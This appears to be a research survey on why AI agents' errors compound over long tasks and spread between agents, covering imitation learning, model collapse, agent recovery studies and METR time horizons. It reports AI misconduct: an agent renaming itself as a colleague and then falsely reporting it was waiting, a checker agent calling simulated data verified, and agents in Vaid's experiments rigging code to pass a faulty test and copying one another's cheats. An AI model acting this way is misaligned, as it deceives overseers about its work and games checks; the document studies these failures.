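x(t+1) = (1 − p − r)·x(t) + p

This is the loop equation from the first section, with a loop gain of 1 − p − r. The share of runs in error settles at p/(p + r). For p = 0.01 and r = 0.2, that is 4.8%, and the share gets very close to it within 20 steps. A run of 10,000 steps is therefore no more likely to end in error than a run of 100. With no repair, the share in error climbs towards 100%, as LeCun predicted.

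| Chance of repair per step (r) | Average length of an error | Long-run share of time in error (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Permanent | 100% |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 50% |
| 0.05 | 20 steps | 17% |
| 0.2 | 5 steps | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 2% |

Self-correction can also make a model less accurate. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same formula for a model that repeatedly reviews its own answer. Suppose that on some question each review spoils a right answer 5% of the time and fixes a wrong one 15% of the time. With repeated reviews, accuracy approaches 0.15/(0.05 + 0.15) = 75%. If the first answer was right 85% of the time, reviewing lowers the model's accuracy.

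Repair also does not limit the total number of mistakes, which grows with the length of the run. With p = 0.01 and r = 0.2, a run of 1,000 steps produces about 10 new mistakes. If each is a wrong payment, a designer still needs a hard cap. The model also assumes that old errors are as easy to repair as new ones, which seems doubtful if later work builds on the old errors.

### Copying an expert

The repair rate is hard to predict because a mistake can put a learned system in a situation its training never covered. Researchers have studied this most closely in imitation learning, where a program learns a task from recordings of an expert. Training a language model to predict the next token of human text is a special case of imitation learning.

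Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver. The driver always stays in the lane, so the recordings never show how to recover after leaving it. In familiar situations, the program makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. After its first mistake, it may be in an unfamiliar situation, where it could be wrong at every remaining step.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total error can therefore grow with the square of the number of steps, T. The chance of a mistake somewhere on the trip is about εT, and a mistake at a random moment spoils about half the trip, which gives roughly εT²/2. Their upper limit is εT². With ε = 0.001, the expected number of wrong steps per trip is:

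| Steps in the trip | If each mistake lasts one step (εT) | If the program never recovers | Upper limit (εT²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 19 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 71 | 160 |

Doubling the length of the trip doubles the error in the second column but roughly quadruples it in the third.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The program first learns from the expert's recordings. Then it drives, and the expert notes the right action for every situation the program gets into. The program retrains on the old and new data together, drives again, and repeats the process. If it tends to end up on the grass, the data soon include examples of getting off the grass.

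With DAgger, the extra error is about uTε, where u is the most extra error that one mistake can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always recover within five steps, u is about 5, and a trip of 200 steps has about one wrong step instead of 19. The error no longer grows with the square of T unless mistakes are irreversible, such as driving off a cliff, in which case u itself grows with T. The ε in this formula is also harder to keep small, because it measures mistakes in all the situations the program reaches, including the strange ones.

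Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a floating track that the kart can fall off. A program that only copied a human player kept falling off, and more recordings didn't help, because the laps were all alike and none showed a recovery. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, each adding one lap, the program never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the copying program often got stuck against obstacles. The expert it copied always jumped from a distance, so the program had no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle until DAgger added them.

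DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training and can judge situations they would never have got into themselves. For many tasks that is expensive or impossible.

### When the penalty for length disappears

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that plain copying is often safer than the εT² limit suggests. An error rate of 0.1% per step over 100 steps can mean that nearly 10% of runs contain a single slip, or that 0.1% of runs are wrong from start to finish. If any slip can ruin a run, the first case is almost a hundred times worse.

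They counted the runs in which the program departs from what the expert would do, instead of the steps at which it does. The two behave identically until the first departure, so the share of runs with a departure is the same whether the program is in control or only predicts the expert's actions. Recordings of the expert are therefore enough to estimate this share, and nothing that happens after a departure can increase it. The average loss is at most this share times R, the difference between the best and worst possible scores for a run.

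The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, the share shrinks as the number of recordings grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the task. If the score is pass or fail, the loss doesn't depend on length either. If the score adds up over the steps, R grows with T, so the loss grows linearly with T rather than quadratically.

Several conditions have to hold:

- The program trains with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises giving a low probability to what the expert actually did. Language models normally train this way.
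- It uses the same parameters at every step, as language models also do.
- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation. With an inconsistent expert and a score that adds up over steps, the number of recordings needed can again grow with T².
- The program is capable of copying the expert exactly.

Under these conditions, even an expert who corrects the program as it learns can't improve on the result in general, though corrections can help on particular problems. In experiments with a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, longer tasks caused no significant extra loss. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, the loss rose with length, which Foster and colleagues attribute to longer sequences needing a more complex expert.

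In these experiments, the program had the same network design as the expert, so in principle it could match the expert. A language model may not be able to match all human writing. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Even if some available model is nearly right about whole texts, next-token training may produce one whose error is larger by a factor that grows with the length of the text. They proved that every training objective that adds up a separate penalty for each token has this problem.

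They also found that the training data contain enough information to avoid this growth in error, but the known method for doing so takes too much computation to be practical. For a simplified class of models, they proved, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient method can come close to removing the growth. These results give LeCun's worry some support, but growth in proportion to length is far milder than the exponential collapse he described.

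### When the error really is exponential

A language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, so it can often do exactly what the expert it imitates did, whereas a robot that sets a steering angle is always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that these small errors can grow exponentially, even in a machine where disturbances die out on their own.

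The proof uses two machines that look identical in the expert's recordings. The expert keeps one quantity at exactly zero, so the recordings never show how to correct a deviation. The program's own small errors then push the quantity away from zero. If the program responds with a correction of strength a, the loop gain in one setting of the proof is |1.5 + a| on the first machine and |a − 0.875| on the second. The best correction for the first machine, a = −1.5, gives a gain of 0 there but 2.375 on the second. The safest compromise still gives a gain of about 1.19 on both.

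Both machines would settle down if the program did nothing. But the program also has to copy how the expert handles a second quantity, and on one of the machines this cancels the effect that kept the first quantity stable.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, for programs that respond smoothly and predictably to what they observe, the error on the worst problems grows at least as fast as 1.05^T, where T is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. If the machine is unstable without the expert's control, the factor can be 2^T for any method that learns only from recordings, which exceeds a million after 20 steps.

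In simulations of a stable machine, the program's score on the expert's recordings improved during training while it got worse at controlling the machine. A designer who looked only at that score would have picked the wrong version. Random actions did better than every learned program because the machine damped them out.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops two remedies, since changing the learning procedure alone can't prevent exponential growth in error. The first is action chunking, in which the program plans four or eight actions and carries them out without reacting to what happens in between. This removed the exponential growth in the simulations because it gives the machine time to settle, but it only works if the machine is stable by itself. The second is for the expert to stray slightly off course while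 making the recordings, so that they include small recoveries. Under suitable conditions, the error then grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

These results concern the worst case. The walking figure that Foster and colleagues tested also had continuous actions, but its errors didn't grow with length. The theorems show that a good test score doesn't rule out exponential growth, but they don't establish how common such growth is.

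### Models trained on the output of other models

Errors can also compound from one model to the next. Developers train new models on data from the internet, which now contains a lot of text written by AI. If each model learns the mistakes of the one before and adds its own, quality may fall with every generation. Researchers call this model collapse.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that the result depends on what happens to the old data. They analysed a simple case in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to data generated by earlier models. Let E be the average squared error of the first model, which learned from real data. If each generation's output replaces all earlier data, the error after G generations is

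E·G

If each generation's output joins the real data and everything generated since, the error is

E·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G²)

which never exceeds 1.65·E. In the first case the loop gain is exactly 1, so each generation keeps all the inherited error and adds the same amount again. In the second, generation i contributes only 1/i of the data, so its effect on the squared error is only 1/i² as large.

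If the developers discard the real data but generate a larger synthetic set each time, the error still grows without limit, though slowly, because the terms shrink only as 1/i. With E = 0.1, the error after 20 generations is 2.0 if they replace the data each time, 0.36 if they generate ever larger synthetic sets, and 0.16 if they keep everything.

Experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models on simple children's stories. When they replaced the data with each new generation, the models got steadily worse, and by the eighth generation one was producing words such as "possibilitant". When they kept all the data, the models performed as well as before or improved slightly. A model that generates molecular shapes gave similar results. But with pictures of faces, the error rose slowly even when they kept all the data, and details such as glasses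 disappeared. So although the finite limit is proven for the simple case, it is only a rough guide to real models.

Later work has narrowed the claim. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, and that the quality of the first model and the proportion of real data also matter. Even a bounded error may count as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. The model trained on accumulated data in the example does badly by that standard. With 100 inputs and about 1,100 examples per generation, its error is 0.16, while 20 generations' worth of real data would reduce the error to about 0.005.

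Checking generated data before training on them acts as a repair step. According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), errors from early generations can persist through later ones, but data that have passed an outside check can work much better than unchecked data, and sometimes better than a full human-written set. But the check has to cover the whole range of good data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) finds that selecting data by comparing them with a small, narrow sample removes variety and drives models towards collapse. A hospital that kept only generated records resembling those of its own patients might gradually lose records of rare diseases.

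### What a designer can change

The errors of a learned system don't have to compound. Whether they do depends on how much of the system's output returns as input, how often something repairs a mistake, and whether the system's surroundings damp errors or amplify them. Designers have some control over all three. They could have the paying agent's harness check each payment against the bank's records instead of the agent's own notes, which stops a false note from causing more payments. They could also train the agent on cases where a payment has already gone wrong, as DAgger would. But no theorem gives p and r for a particular agent, so somebody has to measure them.

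## Do AI agents recover from their mistakes or make them worse?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's mistakes lead to more mistakes by planting some in the record of its earlier work. The task was easy but long. The model got a table of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn it received one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. This required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time.

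### Planted errors

The first models tested answered without writing out any reasoning. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15. Mistakes also became more frequent as the runs went on. Either the growing text was harder for the models to handle, or their own mistakes were leading to new ones.

To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as right if the model added the correct number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, so length matters. But accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

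Making the model bigger didn't solve the problem. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but they got worse as more errors were planted in it. Sinha and colleagues suspect this happens because much of a language model's training rewards the most likely continuation of a text. After a long list of wrong sums, that may be another wrong sum.

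Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which reason at length before answering and were trained with rewards for doing so successfully, weren't affected by their earlier mistakes. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. In models without thinking, deleting the earlier turns also reduced the effect of past mistakes, but telling the models to check their work didn't remove it completely. A harness could also delete earlier turns, as long as it keeps its own record of what the agent has already done.

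However, thinking doesn't make a long task as easy as a short one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking on, chains of simple calculations. The model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but in only 573 when the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain. The drop was bigger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, with chains of 48 and 96 steps. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Self-conditioning can't explain the effect, because Zhao counted only runs with no mistakes up to that point. Some apparent compounding in long tasks may therefore be ordinary difficulty with long inputs, and splitting the job into shorter ones might help.

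### Mistakes that nobody notices

Sinha's models got no feedback on whether their sums were right. Most agents get some, such as an error message from a tool or a web page that contradicts what they expected. Early tests showed that this feedback was often not enough for agents to recover. In Vending-Bench (2025), agents ran a simulated vending business for more than 20 million tokens. Each decision was simple, but according to Wang and colleagues, every model had runs that went off course after it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop.

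They also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

To see how common such failures are, Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together, mostly on research questions. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, read each run in full and recorded where the error began, what evidence contradicted it and how the agents responded. Across 88 of the runs, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of those 68 runs,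 and in one run no agent saw it. In the other 60 (88%), an agent had the evidence but did not act on it. Agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of these runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent whose job was to check results noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified.

Noticing the problem didn't help much either. Something flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and agents tried a fix in 34, usually by replanning or trying again, but no fix fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, and the same loop came back in another form. Wang and colleagues therefore judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, and the agent would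 probably have repeated it. A separate judge that read the neglected evidence could have intervened in 74% of the failures, but nobody has rerun the agents with one to test how many it would prevent.

Nobody measured how well people would agree with Claude's annotations. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and the starting point Claude marked was within one step of theirs in 59% of those. The larger limitation is that the sample included only failed runs, which excludes any run where an agent repaired a mistake and then finished the job. A success rate of zero for repairs is therefore partly a result of how the sample was chosen. In some of the failed runs, agents had fixed earlier mistakes before a different one caused the failure.

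Some failures came from outside the model. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter ended the run. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The people who first labelled these runs mostly blamed one of the agents.

### How often agents repair an error

A fairer estimate of the repair rate needs successful runs as well as failed ones. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) measured the rate for Qwen3-8B, a small model, in two tests of multi-step tool use. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, identified the errors and judged whether the agent later corrected them.

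| | Both tests | BFCL-v3 (using software tools) | τ²-bench (customer service) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 84% | 79% | 96% |
| Steps with an error | 19% | 16% | 29% |
| Errors later corrected | 19% | 19% | 17% |
| Runs with errors in which the agent corrected all of them | 14% | 18% | 3% |

The agent did better than these figures suggest. In τ²-bench, only about 7% of runs were either free of errors or fully corrected, yet the agent scored 33.6%. Many of the uncorrected errors must have been harmless, unless the judge was too strict. The repair model from the previous section treats every error alike, but this evidence suggests that an agent can leave most of its errors uncorrected and still finish a fair number of tasks.

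Li and Cai also tried to train the agent to recover. They looked for points where one attempt at a task had gone worse than another, or where the agent had started repeating itself. They restored the test environment to that point, gave the agent a hint about what to reconsider, and let it continue. They removed the hint during the training update so that the agent would learn to recover without it. In one example, the trained agent entered a spending limit of 20,000 in a dollar field when the user had meant Chinese yuan, then corrected it to $2,857.14.

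Standard reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for finishing the task, reduced the agent's errors but left its recovery rate about the same. Li and Cai's method reduced errors further, but raised the share of errors corrected by only 2.5 percentage points over standard training. Avoiding mistakes and correcting them seem to be partly separate skills, at least in a model of this size.

Larger and newer models recover better, particularly when they are told that they have made a mistake. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 14 agents, each with a different model, in a shared survival game for seven hours. The agents had to find food, make tools, build shelters and fight. Every agent that ran out of food eventually fed itself, and every agent that had an unsuitable building site rejected by the game eventually found a suitable one. All but one of the agents that lacked materials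 or lost a fight later succeeded at a similar task.

The agents were much worse at noticing what they had left undone. A shelter had 37 pieces, which the game counted as the agent built them. It also needed a lock, which took two units of wood and one of stone. The guide described the lock on the same page as the shelter, but the counter didn't include it. Five agents built all 37 pieces, and two of them, running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, moved on to other things without fitting the lock. They received no error message about the missing lock.

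Lin and colleagues ran the game only once, so the differences between individual models could be due to chance. But other researchers have found the same weakness. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared failed runs of an older and a newer model. The newer one was much more likely to change its approach after a mistake instead of repeating it, but agents still struggled without clear feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, likewise reports that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information.

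Persistence can also be costly. The agent running MiMo-V2.6-Pro had 468 building attempts rejected before it found suitable sites, which Lin and colleagues count as a recovery. Those rejections only took up time in the game, whereas each retry by the invoice agent in the first section cost $400.

### Do agents have a half-life?

METR measures how long a task an agent can complete, rather than following individual errors. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. This length is the time a person needs, and the agent may finish much sooner. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach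 up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for how success falls with length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), he suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. If h is the time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

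2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 27-hour half-life would then complete 97% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 27-hour tasks and 25% of 54-hour tasks. We would expect this pattern if failing any step ruined the whole task, as in LeCun's argument. That assumption would also explain how horizons can grow so fast. With an error rate of 1% per step and no repair, an agent has a 50% chance of getting through 69 steps. Cutting the rate to 0.1% raises that to 693 steps.

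The model also makes a prediction that METR's data can test. If the failure rate is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of its half-life. In METR's 2025 measurements it was between a quarter and a sixth, so agents failed at short tasks more often than the model predicts. Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, written in February 2026, he accepts a newer analysis of METR's data that fits the formula

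2^(−(t/h)^k)

This is the half-life model when k = 1, and when k is below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and mostly close to 0.6. The estimate for people was 0.37, so people would do better than agents with the same horizon on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

The choice of curve matters little near the horizon and a great deal far from it. METR uses another curve, the log-logistic, which fits about as well. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the three give:

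| Curve | Succeeds 80% of the time at | Succeeds 99% of the time at |
|---|---|---|
| Constant half-life | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1 minute 24 seconds |
| Log-logistic, with an 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes |

A company that lets an agent pay its suppliers cares most about the last column, which is the least certain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring the 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short. Even the 50% horizons are rough estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions. However, a plausible error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

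### Does a run get safer as it goes on?

If the failure rate really falls during a task, an agent that has worked well for hours deserves more trust than one that has just started. But Zhao proves that METR's curve can't show such a fall, because it compares different tasks, and some tasks are harder than others of the same length.

Suppose that in each hour an agent fails half of the hard tasks it is still working on and 5% of the easy ones, and that it starts with equal numbers of each. In the first hour it fails 27.5% of the tasks. By the fifth hour most of the hard tasks have already failed and nearly all the remaining ones are easy, so the failure rate drops to 8% even though the agent hasn't become more reliable during any single task. METR's data contain signs of such a mixture. According to Zhao, when METR ran an agent several times on the same task, every run had the same result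 in 83% of cases, whereas about 60% would be expected if the runs were independent.

To see how the failure rate changes during a task, researchers have to check the work along the way. Zhao did this with the calculation chains and found that the rate rose as they went on. Runs that got through the first 24 steps of a 48-step chain failed in the second half far more often than a constant rate would predict. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also found that the failure rate accelerates, and that agents choosing their own steps could collapse within sixteen steps. Arithmetic chains differ greatly from a day of software work, where an agent can run tests and fix what fails, so the rate may well fall in some jobs and rise in others. Until someone has measured it for a particular job, a few hours of good work are a poor reason to relax the agent's limits.

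### Erratic or consistently wrong?

Two agents can fail equally often in different ways. Suppose the right answer is 100. One agent always answers 110, and another answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100. The first agent's error is all bias, meaning it is consistently in one direction, while the second's is all variance, because its answers are right on average but scattered.

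Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this distinction in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study how models fail. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models the same questions at least 30 times each and calculated how much of the error was variance. The tests included science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. In all of them, variance made up a larger share of the error as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

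Harder questions also take longer, which could have explained the result, so the researchers split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer answers were still much more erratic, although they were about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but more erratic ones on the hardest, though the second trend was less clear. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. As the models got bigger, they improved faster at aiming for the right target than at staying on course.

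Many agents can do more harm together when they share the same error than when their errors are erratic. If 100 copies of an agent each have a 10% chance of paying the wrong account, and their errors are independent, about 10 will do so, and the chance that more than 20 will is under one in a thousand. If they all share the same misunderstanding, the average loss is the same, but there is a 90% chance that none pays the wrong account and a 10% chance that all 100 do, which is ten times the average.

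Erratic errors are also easier to catch by comparing several attempts. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias did not change. Most actions, such as paying an invoice, can't be repeated and averaged this way. But erratic errors are harder to find in testing. If an agent does something disastrous in 1% of runs, there is about a three in four chance that it won't happen in 30 test runs.

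Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, though they expect consistent errors to dominate in models whose training rewards the wrong thing. Their measure is also limited as a guide to the size of the harm, because it compares separate runs. An agent that pays the wrong account 96 times on one night in ten, and works perfectly on the other nine, counts as erratic, even though its behaviour on the bad night is entirely consistent and the failure is a runaway one.

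### Why a high success rate can mislead

On balance, the evidence favours newer models. They complete much longer tasks, those that think before answering can be immune to self-conditioning, and most of them recover when feedback from a tool or a game shows that something has gone wrong. If the half-life model were right, doubling the horizon every 3.6 months would cut the failure rate on a given task by a factor of about ten in a year. An agent with a 2.7-hour horizon would fail 23% of one-hour tasks, and its successor a year later would fail 2.5%. But companies also give better agents longer tasks. If the tasks grow as fast as the horizon, agents fail as often as before, and each failure puts more work and usually more access at risk.

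These success rates also don't measure how bad a failure is. METR's time horizon counts a run as a failure whether the agent reports that it couldn't finish the task or deletes a database. None of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied did harm outside the test system, because the tests gave the agents little opportunity to do so.

The two invoice agents from the first section show that a more reliable agent can do more harm. Suppose one fails on one night in ten and stops after a single wrong payment of $400. Its average loss is $40 a night. The other fails on only one night in a hundred, but keeps paying until morning and loses $38,400, which averages $384 a night. The second agent fails a tenth as often, but its average loss is almost ten times as large. If its harness allowed only one payment per invoice, its average loss would fall to $4 a night without any improvement in the model.

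## Do failures spread from one AI agent to another?

Suppose a company replaces its single paying agent with 200 agents that share the office work. One of them misreads an email and saves the wrong account number in a shared file, and the agents that use the file send money to the wrong account. This is called contagion, because one agent's output misleads the next. The agents can also fail together without communicating. If they all run on the same model and an update makes it misread European dates, they all pay late on the same morning. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Cutting the links between agents stops contagion but doesn't fix a flaw they all share.

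### When one failure leads to many

How far contagion goes depends on the branching ratio, the average number of further agents that each failed agent brings down. If an agent exchanges work with c others on average, and its error misleads each of them with probability q, the branching ratio is

β = c·q

The loop gain, β, is the average number of other agents that one failed agent directly causes to fail. Suppose each of 200 agents exchanges work with four others on average, and an error misleads a recipient one time in five. Then β is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. The first failure causes an average of 0.8 more, those cause another 0.64, and the average total is at most 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first.

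If an error misleads a recipient half the time, β is 2. The number of new failures then runs 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, until most of the agents that an error reaches have already failed. In a large network with random links, the share S of agents that fail in such an outbreak solves

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

which gives 80%, or about 160 of the 200. About one time in five, the first few errors happen to mislead nobody and the failure dies out anyway.

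*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) uses this formula to show how an audit can miss part of the risk. (Both authors work at the US Federal Reserve but do not write on its behalf.) Suppose a company checks how a fault could spread through shared passwords and tools, and finds a branching ratio of 0.8. If the agents can also persuade one another to take harmful actions, and this adds 0.4, the ratio rises to 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of a large fleet.

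The way agents are linked also affects how an error spreads. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a traceable error in the instructions of the first agent in a team. When the agents worked in a chain, the error passed from one agent to the next, so a check between two agents might stop it.

### Cheating in networks of agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments to test whether cheating spreads between AI agents. The experiments covered six leading models and about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Each agent got a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent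 cheated, a form of reward hacking, if it made its code give the wrong answer to pass that test.

In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, the agents could read a record of their teammates' code. Among agents who saw a cheat labelled as accepted in this record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, with no labels. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Of the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

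Not all of that growth came from the planted cheat. Only six agents were its neighbours, about 3% of the 191 that were free to choose, so at least 8% must have cheated in that first round without seeing it. Some may have reacted to seeing honest code fail. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when the record was empty. The problem also mattered. None of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so part of the gap between 44% and 2% may reflect the problem rather than the neighbours.

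Rejecting a cheat gave little protection. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated. That second figure is harder to interpret because the experiment had no comparison group that saw no cheat, and agents can cheat without an example. When Vaid told lone agents only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 44% cheated. Rejection may have done so little because the next agent could still see a method that passes the test.

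Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Starting with a fresh agent also helped. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the old one's notes.

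These results come mostly from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which ran about 16,000 of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid warns that this difference between models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. He also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The study therefore shows that cheating can spread strongly between agents, but not how often that spread starts in ordinary use.

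Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests. A harness could also keep rejected work out of the shared record, but he hasn't tested whether that stops failures from spreading.

### Does a coordinator contain errors?

Another way to catch errors is to have one agent check the others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each the same computing budget. In independent teams, agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. The paper reports that errors grow by a factor of 17.2 in these teams, and by a factor of 4.4 in centralised teams, where a coordinating agent hands out the work and checks the results.

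Those figures don't count wrong answers. They estimate, from the text that the agents produce during a run, how much extra work results from failures of coordination, with a single agent set at 1. The average failure rates are much closer together:

| Arrangement | Reported amplification | Tasks failed | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 53% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63% | 1.18 |
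| Centralised | 4.4 | 54% | 1.01 |
| Agents debate as equals | 7.8 | 52% | 0.98 |
| Coordinator plus debate | 5.1 | 55% | 1.03 |

The independent agents never read one another's work, so the figure of 17.2 can't measure contagion. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the amplification measure had no significant effect of its own on success.

In the study, teams in which agents reviewed one another's work, or a coordinator reviewed it, made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. But whether a team finished more tasks depended on the work. Compared with one agent, a team with a coordinator succeeded 81% more often at financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, but only half as often at a planning game in which each step depends on the last. A coordinator can also spread its own mistakes to every agent it directs.

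### Copies that fail together

Checking helps less when the checker shares the flaw. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often agents running the same model were wrong about the same questions. The correlation between their errors was 0.68, where 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated and 1 that they always coincided. For N agents with correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

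N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten such agents are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. A market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%.

Some of this correlation may come from the difficulty of the questions rather than a shared flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two unrelated models will agree more than chance predicts if both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. If a company relies on a vote among its agents, the vote fails on the hard questions either way, but the cause matters more when choosing a remedy, since switching to a mixture of models won't make a hard question easier.

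### Why separate groups reduce some risks only slowly

Nagaraj and Lee describe what a shared flaw does to a large fleet. In their example, a fault in the shared model occurs 3% of the time and costs 1 unit of harm per agent. Each agent also has unrelated faults that cost 0.15 on average. The overall average is therefore 0.18. In a very large fleet the unrelated faults even out, but the shared one doesn't. If we look only at the worst 5% of cases, the shared fault occurs in three out of five of them, and the average harm is

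0.15 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.75

This is 0.57 above the overall average. Adding more agents doesn't reduce the excess, and neither does dividing them into groups that all use the same model.

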